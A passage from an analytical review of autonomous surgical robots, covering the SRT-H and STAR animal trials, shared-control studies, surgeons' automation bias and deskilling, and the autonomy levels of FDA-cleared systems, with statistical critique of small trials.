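ZME Science ran a headline about a full operation with no human help and quoted Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, calling the test a full procedure. In their paper, Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy in a surgical procedure". The 17 tasks do not include opening the abdomen, clearing the tissue around the duct and artery, or separating the gallbladder from the liver. The robot worked on organs that the team had bought from a supplier, although ZME Science's mention of "pig cadavers" might suggest whole pigs.

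The most important step left out is clearing the tissue. Surgeons remove fat and membrane until they can clearly see two separate tubes entering the gallbladder. This view, called the critical view of safety, is meant to keep them from clipping the main bile duct. Hansen and colleagues report that people did this clearing by hand before recording any demonstrations. A third robotic arm and a custom rack then held the organ still, and the camera stayed in one place. This describes the training data, but the eight test organs presumably needed the same preparation, because the robot's first task is to grasp a gallbladder whose tubes are already exposed.

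The robot also didn't have to tell the duct from the artery. Its instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", and it places three clips on each and cuts it. The left tube is usually the duct, but the robot would do the same if it were the artery. In the training organs, the cystic duct ended in an opening that the team clamped to keep the bile in, so there was apparently no main bile duct for the robot to clip by mistake. A perfect score under these conditions is evidence of skilful handling, but not of an ability to identify anatomy, which the surgeon would still have to do in supervised use.

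During the tests, people reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot places three clips, makes a cut, places three more clips and cuts again, which implies three instrument changes per gallbladder. This is hardly a shortcoming of the robot, since teleoperated surgery needs the same help. The cameras on the instruments are more of a practical obstacle because they are too bulky to fit through the small openings used in a real operation.

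### How much eight successes can prove

Eight successes in eight trials are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose the robot's true failure rate were 20%. The chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so such a robot could easily have produced this result by luck. To find out what the result rules out, statisticians look for the failure rate f at which eight straight successes would have had only a 5% chance:

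(1 − f)⁸ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

At 95% confidence, the trials rule out only failure rates above about 31%. A two-sided 95% interval, which many journals prefer, would put the upper limit at 37%.

Counting tasks instead of whole gallbladders doesn't add information about how often the robot completes all 17 tasks in a run. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 tasks, so its failure rate per task is at most about 2.2%. But a robot that fails 2.2% of its tasks completes all 17 only about 69% of the time, so the upper limit on the failure rate for a whole gallbladder is still 31%.

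According to the *SRT-H* website, the chance of failure grows with the length of the procedure. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot would complete all 17 steps with probability 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%. To complete 95% of its runs, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% per step. A robot with a 99% success rate per step would also have about a one in four chance of finishing eight gallbladders in a row, so the published result isn't enough to tell such a robot from a much more reliable one.

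Steps are rarely independent, because one awkwardly placed duct can cause trouble in several of them. A robot with 99% reliable steps would complete between 83% and 99% of its runs, with the low end reached if no two failures fell on the same organ and the high end if all the failures fell on the same few organs.

Self-correction raises the success rate considerably. If a step goes wrong with probability q and the robot recovers with probability r, the step fails for good with probability q(1 − r). A robot that goes wrong in 10% of its steps but recovers from 90% of those errors has a final failure rate of 1% per step. SRT-H needed about six corrections in each run of 17 tasks. If errors were equally likely in every task and none had been corrected, it would have completed fewer than one run in 1,000. The corrections are therefore probably the main reason it completed all eight runs, and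 their reliability matters more than the robot's accuracy at the first attempt. The eight runs included about 48 corrections, all successful, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% per correction.

These limits apply only to organs like those in the test. When Hansen and colleagues collected the training data, they excluded about 10% of the organs, for example because the duct and artery crossed or the artery branched. If patients had such unusual anatomy equally often and the robot always failed on it, its overall success rate would be at most about 90%. In a hospital, either the robot or the surgeon would have to recognise these cases before the first clip.

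### Sewing bowel in live pigs

STAR has been sewing bowel in live pigs since 2016. In the first version, the surgical team held the bowel steady outside the body, and the robot placed its stitches one at a time while a person supervised. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports that the robot adjusted its plan as the tissue moved, and that the researchers had programmed it for this procedure only. "Bests" can only refer to the quality of the stitching, because the robot took more than 50 minutes on average in the pigs, much longer than open surgery by hand, according to the veterinary news site MRCVSonline.

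The 2022 version worked inside the abdomen, which is much harder. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, describes the animal trial in detail. The team operated on four pigs with the robot and on a fifth by ordinary keyhole surgery, and kept the animals for a week before examining the joins.

People did much of the work. A surgeon found and cut a loop of bowel, then hung the two ends inside the abdomen with temporary stitches. The operator chose a plan, fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch, and approved each firing of the needle. An assistant cleared away loose thread. If a stitch missed one of the two layers of bowel, the operator shifted the tool slightly on the screen and repeated the stitch.

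The robot placed 86 stitches in the four pigs, and the operator had to adjust 29 of them. The average adjustment was 3.85 mm, more than the planned 3 mm between neighbouring stitches, and the largest was 8.15 mm. Almost half of the adjusted stitches were at the corners.

A join took between 21 and 22 stitches on average. The robot placed 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, so if errors were independent, it would complete a join without any adjustment about once in 7,000 tries. Hardly any join would therefore have been acceptable without supervision. The researchers added the approval before each firing more as a precaution, to protect the animals and comply with the rules on their care.

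In the fifth pig, the person sewing by hand had to reposition the needle on 9 of 21 stitches (43%), compared with 34% for the robot. One animal is too few to show that the robot was better. The two percentages also measure different things, because the person noticed and corrected all nine errors alone, while the robot needed a human's help with each of its 29 errors.

The robot took 62 minutes on average, compared with about 26 by hand. Planning took 8.5 minutes, supervision about 10, and turning the tool safely roughly another minute. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the speed limits, which the researchers made even stricter for the live animals.

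After a week, the joins had healed about as well as the one sewn by hand, with similar scarring and inflammation. The channel through the bowel was about 89% open. To test the joins' strength, the researchers inflated each section of bowel until the join gave way or the pressure reached 1.2 psi, where they stopped to preserve the tissue. The four readings averaged 0.69 psi, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Because no reading could exceed 1.2 psi, a spread that wide means at least one join gave way below about 0.2 psi (roughly 10 millimetres of mercury), far below the average.

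Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons in making leak-free joins. The animals' survival and healed tissue give this some support, but the conclusion is optimistic given four pigs, one comparison and at least one weak join. Even if all four operations counted as successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 53%, by the same calculation used for the gallbladders.

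Later reviews sometimes overstate the animal results. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that STAR placed stitches more consistently than expert surgeons in four pigs. That comparison comes from the phantoms, and no expert panel sewed the pigs. In the phantoms, STAR's stitch spacing varied by 26% of its average, while the surgeons' varied by 41% with a da Vinci and 45% in ordinary keyhole surgery. The surgeons also put their stitches closer together, 1.6 and 2.3 mm apart on average, because the researchers had asked them to sew as they would in a patient.

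STAR depends on markers that stay in the body and that regulators may be reluctant to approve. Saeidi and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to find the corners of the bowel in ordinary camera images. The networks were off by an average of 2.6 pixels, well within the 11 pixels the researchers considered acceptable. But all 50 images came from one 45-second video of one excised piece of intestine, and the researchers used alternate images for training and testing. Each test image therefore had near neighbours in the training set, which made the test very easy.

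### Other live-animal tests

A group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong has tried to do without markers. Its press release (CUHK, 2025) describes software that uses only the endoscope's images. One part identifies the tissue and instruments and estimates distances. The researchers trained another part to select movements, using reinforcement learning in a simulator, and transferred it to a real robot without further training. The robot steers by continually comparing the camera image with the instrument's intended position.

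The researchers ran this software on Sentire, a commercial surgical robot, in a live animal. The robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. These tasks carry very different risks, from a few seconds' delay if the robot drops the gauze to possible bleeding if it places a clip badly. The test is valuable because one system performed three kinds of task in living tissue, whereas STAR could only sew. But the press release does not include the number of attempts, the success rate or how often a person stepped in, so readers cannot use it to estimate how reliable the robot is.

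MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* describes the same animal test. CUHK calls the test "pre-clinical", which is the correct term because it involved no patients. The university's staff also describe the robot as a possible third hand for the surgeon and an example of an AI copilot, which seems fair for a system that performs short tasks.

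The boldest claim comes from Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, which makes the Toumai surgical robot. News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* reports the company's statement that on 24 December 2025 the robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a 30 kg pig by itself. It reportedly got 88% of the procedure right at the first attempt and corrected the rest as it went.

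This is a company's claim, apparently with no published paper to support it. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* describes the 88% as a share of the steps, but the figure means little without the number of steps. It could be 7 out of 8 or 22 out of 25. If it was 7 out of 8, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 47% to almost 100%. The reports also disagree about what the robot did. Firstpost writes that it carried out "nearly the entire procedure", which suggests that people did some of it, but the headline describes the robot as working without any human assistance.

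If the account is accurate, one animal is enough to show that a robot can clamp and cut a bile duct in a living pig, which SRT-H has not done. But one success is almost no evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 90% of the time would still have a one in ten chance of succeeding on its first pig.

The four tests with the clearest claims compare as follows.

| Test | Trials | What people did | What counted as success | How often someone stepped in |
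|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H, clipping and cutting | 8 excised gallbladders | Probably exposed both tubes and fixed the organ; reloaded clips and changed tools | All 17 tasks completed | Never |
| STAR, joining bowel (2022) | 4 live pigs, 86 stitches | Cut and hung the bowel, placed markers, chose plans, approved each firing | Stitch right at first attempt; healing and leak tests after a week | 29 stitches adjusted |
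| Hong Kong, three tasks | Live animal, number of trials not announced | Not announced | Task completed | Not announced |
| Toumai, bile duct (company claim) | 1 live pig | Not announced | Procedure completed, 88% at first attempt | Never, according to the company |

The robots can't be ranked fairly by the last column. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, and none of these corrections counts as a failure. STAR, which was also working in a living animal, had no comparable way to recover on its own, so every misplaced stitch became an intervention.

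As of 2026, the most complete animal result is in camera control. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that aimed the endoscope for entire soft-tissue operations in live animals. Its software tracks the stage of the operation and what the surgeon's instruments are doing, and chooses the view to match. The view was consistently better than with a human assistant, and the reported workload was lower. It is easier for a robot to assist for a whole operation with the camera than with clipping or sewing, because errors compound much less when a bad view does no lasting damage and the next one replaces it.

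Other animal work from 2026 provides little evidence about robots performing surgical tasks autonomously. The bronchoscope that reached seven targets in a live pig only had to steer to them, and a humanoid robot that operated on live animals in July was teleoperated and had no autonomy.

### What living tissue adds

STAR provides the best comparison between bench and live-animal performance because the same robot did the same task in both. The operator adjusted 17% of the stitches on phantoms and 34% in pigs. Saeidi and colleagues list several causes for the increase. The animals differed in size, which changed where the openings had to go and what the robot could reach. Gas leaked from the abdomen, the temporary stitches pulled on flexible skin, and the tool bent where it passed through the abdominal wall. Some of the bowel also swelled too much to fit into the jaws of the suturing tool.

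Unlike a phantom or a dead organ, living tissue can swell when it is injured. If a robot plans from measurements taken at the start of an operation, those measurements may become inaccurate as handling changes the tissue's shape and thickness.

Breathing moves the tissue during surgery. STAR's breathing tracker was correct in 90% of 60 samples from the pigs, about as often as on the bench. SRT-H has not had to handle this motion. At 14 breaths a minute, each breath lasts a little over four seconds, so the tubes would be in a different place each time a planner sampled the scene at three-second intervals. The faster second network might compensate for this, but that would need to be tested on moving tissue.

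Bowel also moves on its own as it pushes its contents along. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, lists this among the difficulties of operating in a living body, along with differences in anatomy and the similar texture of neighbouring organs. The review gives anatomy, more than instruments or technique, as the main reason why fully autonomous surgery will take a long time. The lungs and the large vessels near the heart make the problem worse in the chest and, according to the thoracic review, will probably delay autonomous tasks there.

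The artery in an excised gallbladder has no blood pressure, so it doesn't bleed if the scissors nick it or a clip sits loosely, and the robot can still complete all 17 tasks. In a living animal, the same errors could cause bleeding that ends the run. Kim and colleagues put red dye on the tissue to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well although it had not trained on tissue that looked like this. The test is useful evidence about how the robot handles changes in colour, but dye doesn't well up from a cut, collect in a pool or hide the tube that the robot has to clip next.

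Smoke and fog on the lens can also hide the tissue. Smoke comes mostly from electrically heated tools, which surgeons often use to clear tissue and to separate the gallbladder from the liver. SRT-H avoided smoke partly because it used clips and scissors, and partly because its 17 tasks leave out the stages that produce most of it.

### What healthy pigs cannot show

Live pigs bleed, breathe and heal, but laboratory pigs are usually young and healthy. Many patients who need their gallbladder out have an inflamed one, with thick, fragile tissue and a duct that is hard to find. Others have scars from earlier operations or a lot of fat around the organs, or take drugs that prevent clotting. Surgeons make more mistakes with these patients, and a robot trained on healthy anatomy would probably do worst on them. A patient having bowel surgery may also have cancer or poor blood flow, which can keep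 even a well-sewn join from healing.

The team examined the joins in the pigs' bowels on the seventh day. A week is long enough to show early healing and some leaks, but too short to show later complications, such as scar tissue narrowing the bowel, which can take months.

Animal trials are also much too small to detect rare injuries. When no failures occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that a robot causes a serious injury in fewer than 1% of operations would therefore take about 300 consecutive operations without one, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. STAR's 2022 trial included only four operations. Trials in pigs can reveal common problems, such as tissue that doesn't fit the tool, but only records from very large numbers of patients could reveal an injury that happens once in 1,000 operations.

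## Experiments on surgeons who share control or supervise

The animal trials measured what a robot could do with a person nearby to correct it, but they provide little evidence of how well that person caught and corrected its errors. A surgeon may work better with a machine's help and still miss its mistakes, or may slowly lose the skill needed to take over. Researchers have tested the benefits of assistance much more often than either of these risks.

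### Guidance forces in user trials

In *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers to steer a simulated ring along a bent wire without touching it. Each person did the task without guidance and with two kinds of guidance force, after five minutes of practice with each. The order varied between people, so practice should not have favoured any one condition.

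The linear guidance pulled the hand back towards the wire with a force that grew steadily with distance, up to 1.2 newtons at 15 mm. The progressive guidance reached the same maximum but pulled half as hard near the wire.

| Guidance | Average contacts with the wire | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 96 s |
| Linear | 20.9 | 75 s |
| Progressive | 24.4 | 84 s |

Linear guidance reduced contacts by 34% and time by 22%, and both differences were statistically significant, so people became more accurate without slowing down. The size of the reduction in contacts is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 18 contacts.

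The improvements with progressive guidance were not significant. Varga and colleagues suggest that its changing stiffness may have demanded more thought. A simpler explanation is that it guided the ring with less force. The 20 mm ring touches the wire when its centre is about 10 mm off, and the progressive force is weaker than the linear force at every distance up to that point. At 5 mm, for example, it is 0.2 newtons rather than 0.4. The researchers didn't test the two kinds of guidance against each other, so the difference between them could be chance.

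This is good evidence that correct guidance helps people follow a path. But the software had the wire's exact position, which no surgical robot has for a duct under fat. The volunteers' experience with teleoperation ranged from none to advanced, and they worked from a flat screen. Varga and colleagues acknowledge that people probably relied more on the forces because they couldn't see depth, so the benefit could be smaller at a console with a three-dimensional picture.

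The suturing trial in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* has the same limitation. Users were faster and more satisfied with its system than with ordinary teleoperation, but the researchers gave them a two-dimensional picture with a 50-millisecond delay, partly to emphasise the gap between what the person and the robot could sense. This is a reasonable way to test whether the robot can compensate for what the user cannot sense, but it probably exaggerates the benefit for a surgeon with a good view.

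In the reinforcement-learning study of haptic shared control by Zhang and colleagues, two operators each made five attempts with each of six robot controllers, 60 attempts in all. They never did the task without assistance or rated their workload, so the study can't show whether sharing control helps. The results do show that a success rate can miss a lot of conflict between operator and robot. With one controller, the operators reached the target in 7 of 10 attempts, even though the operator's estimated force opposed the robot's 99.7% of the time that both were pushing.

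### Six eye surgeons and an automatic light

Few trials use experienced surgeons. Marinho, Koyama and colleagues (2025) recruited six surgeons, each with more than ten years of experience in retinal surgery, for *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*. The surgeons used a needle to touch five small targets at the back of a model eye, first with a robot and then by hand.

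An eye surgeon normally holds an instrument in one hand and a light in the other. In ordinary teleoperation, the surgeon controlled both through the robot. In the shared version, the surgeon moved only the needle, and software moved the light to keep the needle tip visible. The medians were as follows:

| Measure | By hand | Teleoperation | Automatic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | 200 μm | 100 μm | 100 μm |
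| Workload, out of 20 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| Average force on the back of the eye | 25 mN | 61 mN | 38 mN |
| Time | 46 s | 72 s | 75 s |

Marinho and colleagues conclude that the shared version can improve expert surgeons' accuracy, because the surgeons' error was significantly lower with it than by hand. But the median error was just as low in ordinary teleoperation, so most of the improvement probably came from the robot's steadiness rather than from sharing the work. The surgeons also said they hardly had to move the light during teleoperation, so there was little for the software to do.

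Another weakness of the comparison with manual surgery is that every surgeon worked by hand last, because changing the equipment took a long time. Practice or tiredness could therefore have affected the result. An initial test across all three methods also found no significant difference on any measure.

The higher forces with the robot are a concern because the retina is delicate, and a surgeon can touch the right spot but still press too hard. Automating the light might matter more for a harder task, such as injecting a blood vessel in the retina, because the surgeon would have to keep moving both hands.

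### Cameras that follow the operation

Camera automation has produced more consistent benefits, at least on training tasks. In teleoperation, surgeons often have to stop using the instruments to move the camera, so automating it removes an interruption. In one trial with ten people, summarised by Colan and colleagues, a camera that adapted to the stage of a pick-and-place task reduced completion time by about 25% and lowered workload. In another, a camera that followed the instruments reduced mental workload and gave users more confidence than the other control methods. A gesture-controlled camera reduced workload and motion sickness.

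Automating other supporting work had similar effects. When software suctioned away blood on a phantom, surgeons reported a lower workload and repositioned their handles less often. A robot that helped pass the needle cut the time for the grasping and pulling part of suturing by 60% and for the whole task by 20%. If the other parts took as long as before, grasping and pulling made up about a third of the original time, so even perfect automation of that part could have saved no more than that.

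Performance also depends on which part of the task is automated. In a simulated task that used grippers and an electrically heated cutting tool, people found the cutting tool about twice as demanding to control as the grippers. Teams did best when a person controlled the grippers and software controlled the cutter, succeeding every time and having fewer collisions. This complicates the usual advice to leave the riskiest step to the surgeon, because the step where the surgeon most needs help can also be the one where a mistake does the most harm.

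These results come from a favourable sample. Colan and colleagues assessed 96 full papers and kept 32, excluding 41 for not reporting on human factors. About 62% of the included studies used phantoms, and the rest used simulations or excised tissue. Participants can also usually tell when a camera moves by itself, so those who like the idea may rate their workload lower.

### Whether novices gain more than experts

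Novices generally seem to gain more. In a trial on excised tissue, less experienced surgeons benefited more from automatic camera control and rated it as easier to use, probably because they have more room to improve and less attention to spare for the camera.

Marinho and colleagues also tested 12 engineering students with no surgical training, assigning four to each method and having each student repeat the needle task ten times. Students reached a consistent accuracy sooner with the automatic light than by hand, and their workload fell faster. The groups didn't differ significantly in the accuracy they would eventually reach with practice. The automation may therefore have shortened learning without raising final skill, but four students per method is too few to be confident of either.

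Experts and novices also rate the same equipment differently. In *Manual, Joystick, or Haptic Control?* (2026), an experiment on steering catheters with a robot, novices reported more mental and physical demand than experts and less confidence in their performance. Turning force feedback on or off made no significant difference to workload. Force feedback lets the operator feel resistance but doesn't guide the hand, so the result provides little evidence about guidance. The experiment does suggest that trials should compare each person with and without help, which the copilot bronchoscope study didn't do.

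Assistance that suits a beginner may hinder an expert who wants to take a different path. One solution is to reduce the assistance as skill increases. *Human-robot cooperation for teleoperation in robotic surgery*, a thesis based on experiments with a research version of the da Vinci, reports that adaptive assistance can help novices without significantly impeding experts. This result is encouraging, but the lack of a significant effect on experts doesn't rule out some harm to their performance.

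### What a workload score measures

Most of these trials measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the person also compares the six in pairs and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and each rating's weight w is the number of times the person picked it. With ratings r, the score is

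workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

The weights can differ greatly between people. In the eye experiment, one surgeon gave time pressure a weight of 5 and performance a weight of 0, while another gave time pressure 0 and performance 4. If both had rated time pressure 6 points higher, the first surgeon's score would have risen by 2 points and the second's would have stayed the same.

The first of these surgeons also shows that a low workload score doesn't always mean good performance. Workload fell from 13.5 by hand to 4.0 with the automatic light, by far the largest drop in the group, but the surgeon's average force on the back of the eye rose from 46 to 122 millinewtons. The force was even higher in ordinary teleoperation, at 165 millinewtons, so the automatic light didn't necessarily cause the increase. The workload score gave performance no weight, so it could hardly reflect the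 greater force.

When workload falls, the surgeon may use the freed attention to study the anatomy or plan the next step, or may disengage and stop following what the robot is doing. Ratings for mental demand and effort would drop in either case.

A common way to measure a surgeon's spare attention is to add a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. But a surgeon may respond quickly either because the robot has reduced their workload or because they have stopped watching it. A better test is to introduce an error in the robot's work and measure whether and how soon the surgeon notices. The assistance has relieved surgeons if their workload falls and they catch errors as reliably and as quickly as before, but it has disengaged them if they catch fewer errors or take longer to catch them.

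Eye tracking measures attention continuously but less directly. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, describe a robot for placing screws in the spine that estimates the surgeon's attention from gaze. They argue that the robot should act by itself only while the surgeon is fully concentrated. This would be a stronger safeguard than a hold-to-run pedal, but people can look directly at a problem without noticing it.

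### Noticing the machine's errors

None of the surgical trials above introduced a robot error without warning and timed how long the surgeon took to take over. STAR's operator corrected many misplaced stitches in pigs but never had to react to a moving needle, because the robot waited for approval before each stitch.

The closest surgical evidence concerns on-screen guidance. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Some saw ordinary video, while others saw the same video with the anatomy outlined. The researchers had placed a loose screw and signs of a serious complication near the target without telling the participants.

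The outlines improved accuracy, reducing the median distance from the target from 4.1 to 2.1 mm. But only 1 of the 15 surgeons with outlines noticed either of the unexpected findings, compared with 12 of the 17 without outlines. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this drawback. The surgeons were steering the endoscope themselves, so manual control doesn't guarantee that a surgeon will notice something unexpected in view.

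Radiology provides evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

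Experience therefore helped, but didn't prevent the bias. The same bias could affect plan approval, where a surgeon also judges a proposal on a screen. The result is less relevant to watching a robot move, because the surgeon can see a tool drifting, while a wrong grade has no comparable visible sign of error.

An experiment outside medicine comes closer to supervision. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels. In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually got stuck at a point the researchers had chosen. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so all participants saw the same events until they intervened.

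Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced operators, who waited until closer to the planned failure. Jiang and colleagues explain that people familiar with the robot gave it more time to solve the problem itself. Waiting is sensible when the only consequence is a stationary robot in a tunnel. Near an artery, the same delay could let a recoverable error become an injury, so experience with a surgical robot could make a supervisor better at recognising faults but slower to act on them. Only five of the participants were experienced, and the task involved no living tissue.

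The design would transfer well to surgery. Surgeons could all watch the same set of recordings of a robot clipping a duct, including a few in which the clip applier drifts towards the wrong tube. Starting from when the error first became visible, researchers would time how long each surgeon took to notice it and to gain control of the instruments, and measure how far the tool had moved by then. These measurements could replace the one-second reaction time assumed in the earlier stopping-distance calculation. Researchers would need a second stage, on a simulator or phantom, to test how well the surgeons repaired the damage.

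The errors would have to be rare, because people who expect a failure in every run, as happened in the tunnel scenarios, are probably more alert than a surgeon on the robot's hundredth uneventful operation. But rare errors produce little data. If each of 20 surgeons faced one unexpected error and 14 caught it, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 46% to 88%. A reliable estimate would need surgeons from many hospitals.

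### Keeping the skill to take over

Supervision may also weaken the skill it depends on. A surgeon who always has help with suturing gets less practice at suturing alone, and may have to take over at the most difficult moment of the operation.

The most direct evidence comes from training. In *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2023), 40 people who had never performed robotic surgery enrolled in a five-day study of a simulated ring-on-wire task. Some trained with forces that guided them towards the correct path, some with forces that pushed them away from it, and some with neither. On the final day, when everyone worked without these forces, the group that had trained with guidance did worst on a combined measure of error and time.

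This suggests that people can come to rely on guidance instead of learning the movement. But the participants were beginners, so the result doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. In one of the camera trials reviewed by Colan and colleagues, however, 26 novices appeared to learn good camera habits from an automatic camera.

Evidence on experienced doctors comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

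The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. It also compared different patients before and after. The centres became busier, with total colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose an ability. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software's prompts.

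The evidence is even more indirect for surgical robots, because finding growths depends mainly on attention and recognition, while taking over from a robot also requires skilled hand movements. Supervising surgeons might lose manual skill faster than these doctors' detection declined, because the doctors still performed every examination themselves. The surgeons might also lose skill more slowly if they still did most of each operation by hand.

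Hospitals could protect manual skill by having surgeons regularly perform some of the automated tasks themselves. This practice is realistic, but if the assistance makes operations safer, some patients get a less safe operation. Simulators avoid that problem and can include emergencies too dangerous to stage in a patient, such as an artery that starts bleeding while the robot holds a half-finished stitch. Practice should include taking over from the robot, because a surgeon who sews well from the first stitch may still struggle to finish a stitch that the robot began.

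Hospitals would also need to check whether the practice is working, and patient outcomes are too coarse a measure for this. An 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study requires about 820 examinations before and 820 after, but the 19 doctors averaged only about 42 each in the first period. A hospital relying on outcomes would therefore be very unlikely to notice one doctor's decline. Regular simulator tests without assistance, scored on errors, force and time, could reveal it much sooner.

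Trainees need a different approach because they have no earlier skill to maintain. They could start with guidance that is gradually withdrawn, then pass an unassisted test before supervising a robot on that task. The ring-on-wire result suggests that the test must be unassisted, because a trainee who performs well with guidance may not perform well without it.

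## Partly autonomous systems already used on patients

Since the early 1990s, surgeons have operated on patients with robots that cut bone or prostate tissue by themselves. Trials of these robots measured pain, function and complications, which matter more to a patient than how well a robot handles an excised organ. But the trials compared ordinary surgery with a whole package of imaging, planning, tool and robot, so their results are better evidence about particular products than about autonomy.

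### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in US databases and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, including 15 older ones that received another clearance in that period. They placed 42 robots at autonomy level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher.

The level 3 robots are TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants; iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which positions a needle guide for prostate biopsies; and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles. The four level 2 robots are AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for the prostate; Senhance, a teleoperated robot with automatic camera control; CorPath GRX, which a doctor steers through blood vessels with a joystick, with some movements automated; and TMINI, a hand-held bone-cutting tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand.

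Lee and colleagues' figures give little support to the trend they see toward greater autonomy. Of the 34 robots that were new since 2015, 30 (88%) were at level 1, three were at level 2 and one was at level 3. Of the 15 older robots, 12 (80%) were at level 1. The newest level 3 robot dates from 2015. The comparison is rough because the older group contains only machines that were still gaining clearances, but it doesn't show the market moving toward higher levels of autonomy.

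Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical data. The more autonomous robots had it more often, with six of the seven at levels 2 and 3 compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1. Even a small study without a comparison group would count as clinical data.

The records are also incomplete about software. Manufacturers reported machine learning to the FDA for two robots, Senhance and Cirq, and advertised it for three others, including ARTAS iX, whose FDA summaries don't mention it.

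The search by Lee and colleagues ended in December 2023. AquaBeam's manufacturer, Procept BioRobotics, has since obtained further clearances for it. Innolitics (2024), a company that republishes FDA records, lists one in September 2024, and FDA's *AQUABEAM Robotic System* (2026) lists another in June 2026. Procept has also introduced a successor for the same operation, HYDROS, which it advertises as offering AI-assisted treatment planning. If the software drafts the outline of the tissue to remove and the surgeon approves it, HYDROS would fit the usual description of level 3, but the surgeon would still supervise the cutting.

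Automatic treatment of human tissue is already routine if we count machines that few people call robots. Gumbs and colleagues point out that lasers for correcting eyesight carry out a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, and that radiosurgery machines deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises.

The systems with the most relevant divisions of work compare as follows.

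| System | Who plans | Who moves the tool | How the surgeon stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot and Mako, bone cutting | Surgeon, on a CT scan | Surgeon, inside a boundary | Stops moving the tool |
| TSolution One, bone milling | Surgeon, with planning software and a CT scan | Robot | Stop button on a hand-held control |
| AquaBeam, prostate tissue | Surgeon, on live ultrasound | Robot | Foot pedal |
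| iSR'obot Mona Lisa, biopsy | Software proposes, doctor can change the plan | Robot positions the guide, doctor inserts the needle | Doesn't insert the needle |
| ARTAS iX, hair follicles | Doctor sets the area, software picks follicles | Robot | Stop control |
| Senhance, camera only | No fixed plan; the camera responds to the operation | Robot | Goes back to steering the camera |

### Bone cutting inside a boundary

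Engineers at Imperial College London designed Acrobot, short for "active constraint robot", as an alternative to automatic milling. In their 1997 paper, *Active Compliance in Robotic Surgery*, they objected that a surgeon who watches an automatic cut can stop it in an emergency but has little direct contact with the task. With Acrobot, the surgeon pushes the cutter by hand, and the motors allow movement only within permitted regions. The team had to fix the patient's leg rigidly to a frame because these regions did not move with the bone.

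*Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement* (Cobb, Henckel and colleagues, 2006) compared Acrobot with conventional instruments in 27 patients who needed a partial knee replacement. One patient had surgery on both knees, so there were 13 knees in the robot group and 15 in the conventional group. The main outcome was leg alignment, measured on a CT scan.

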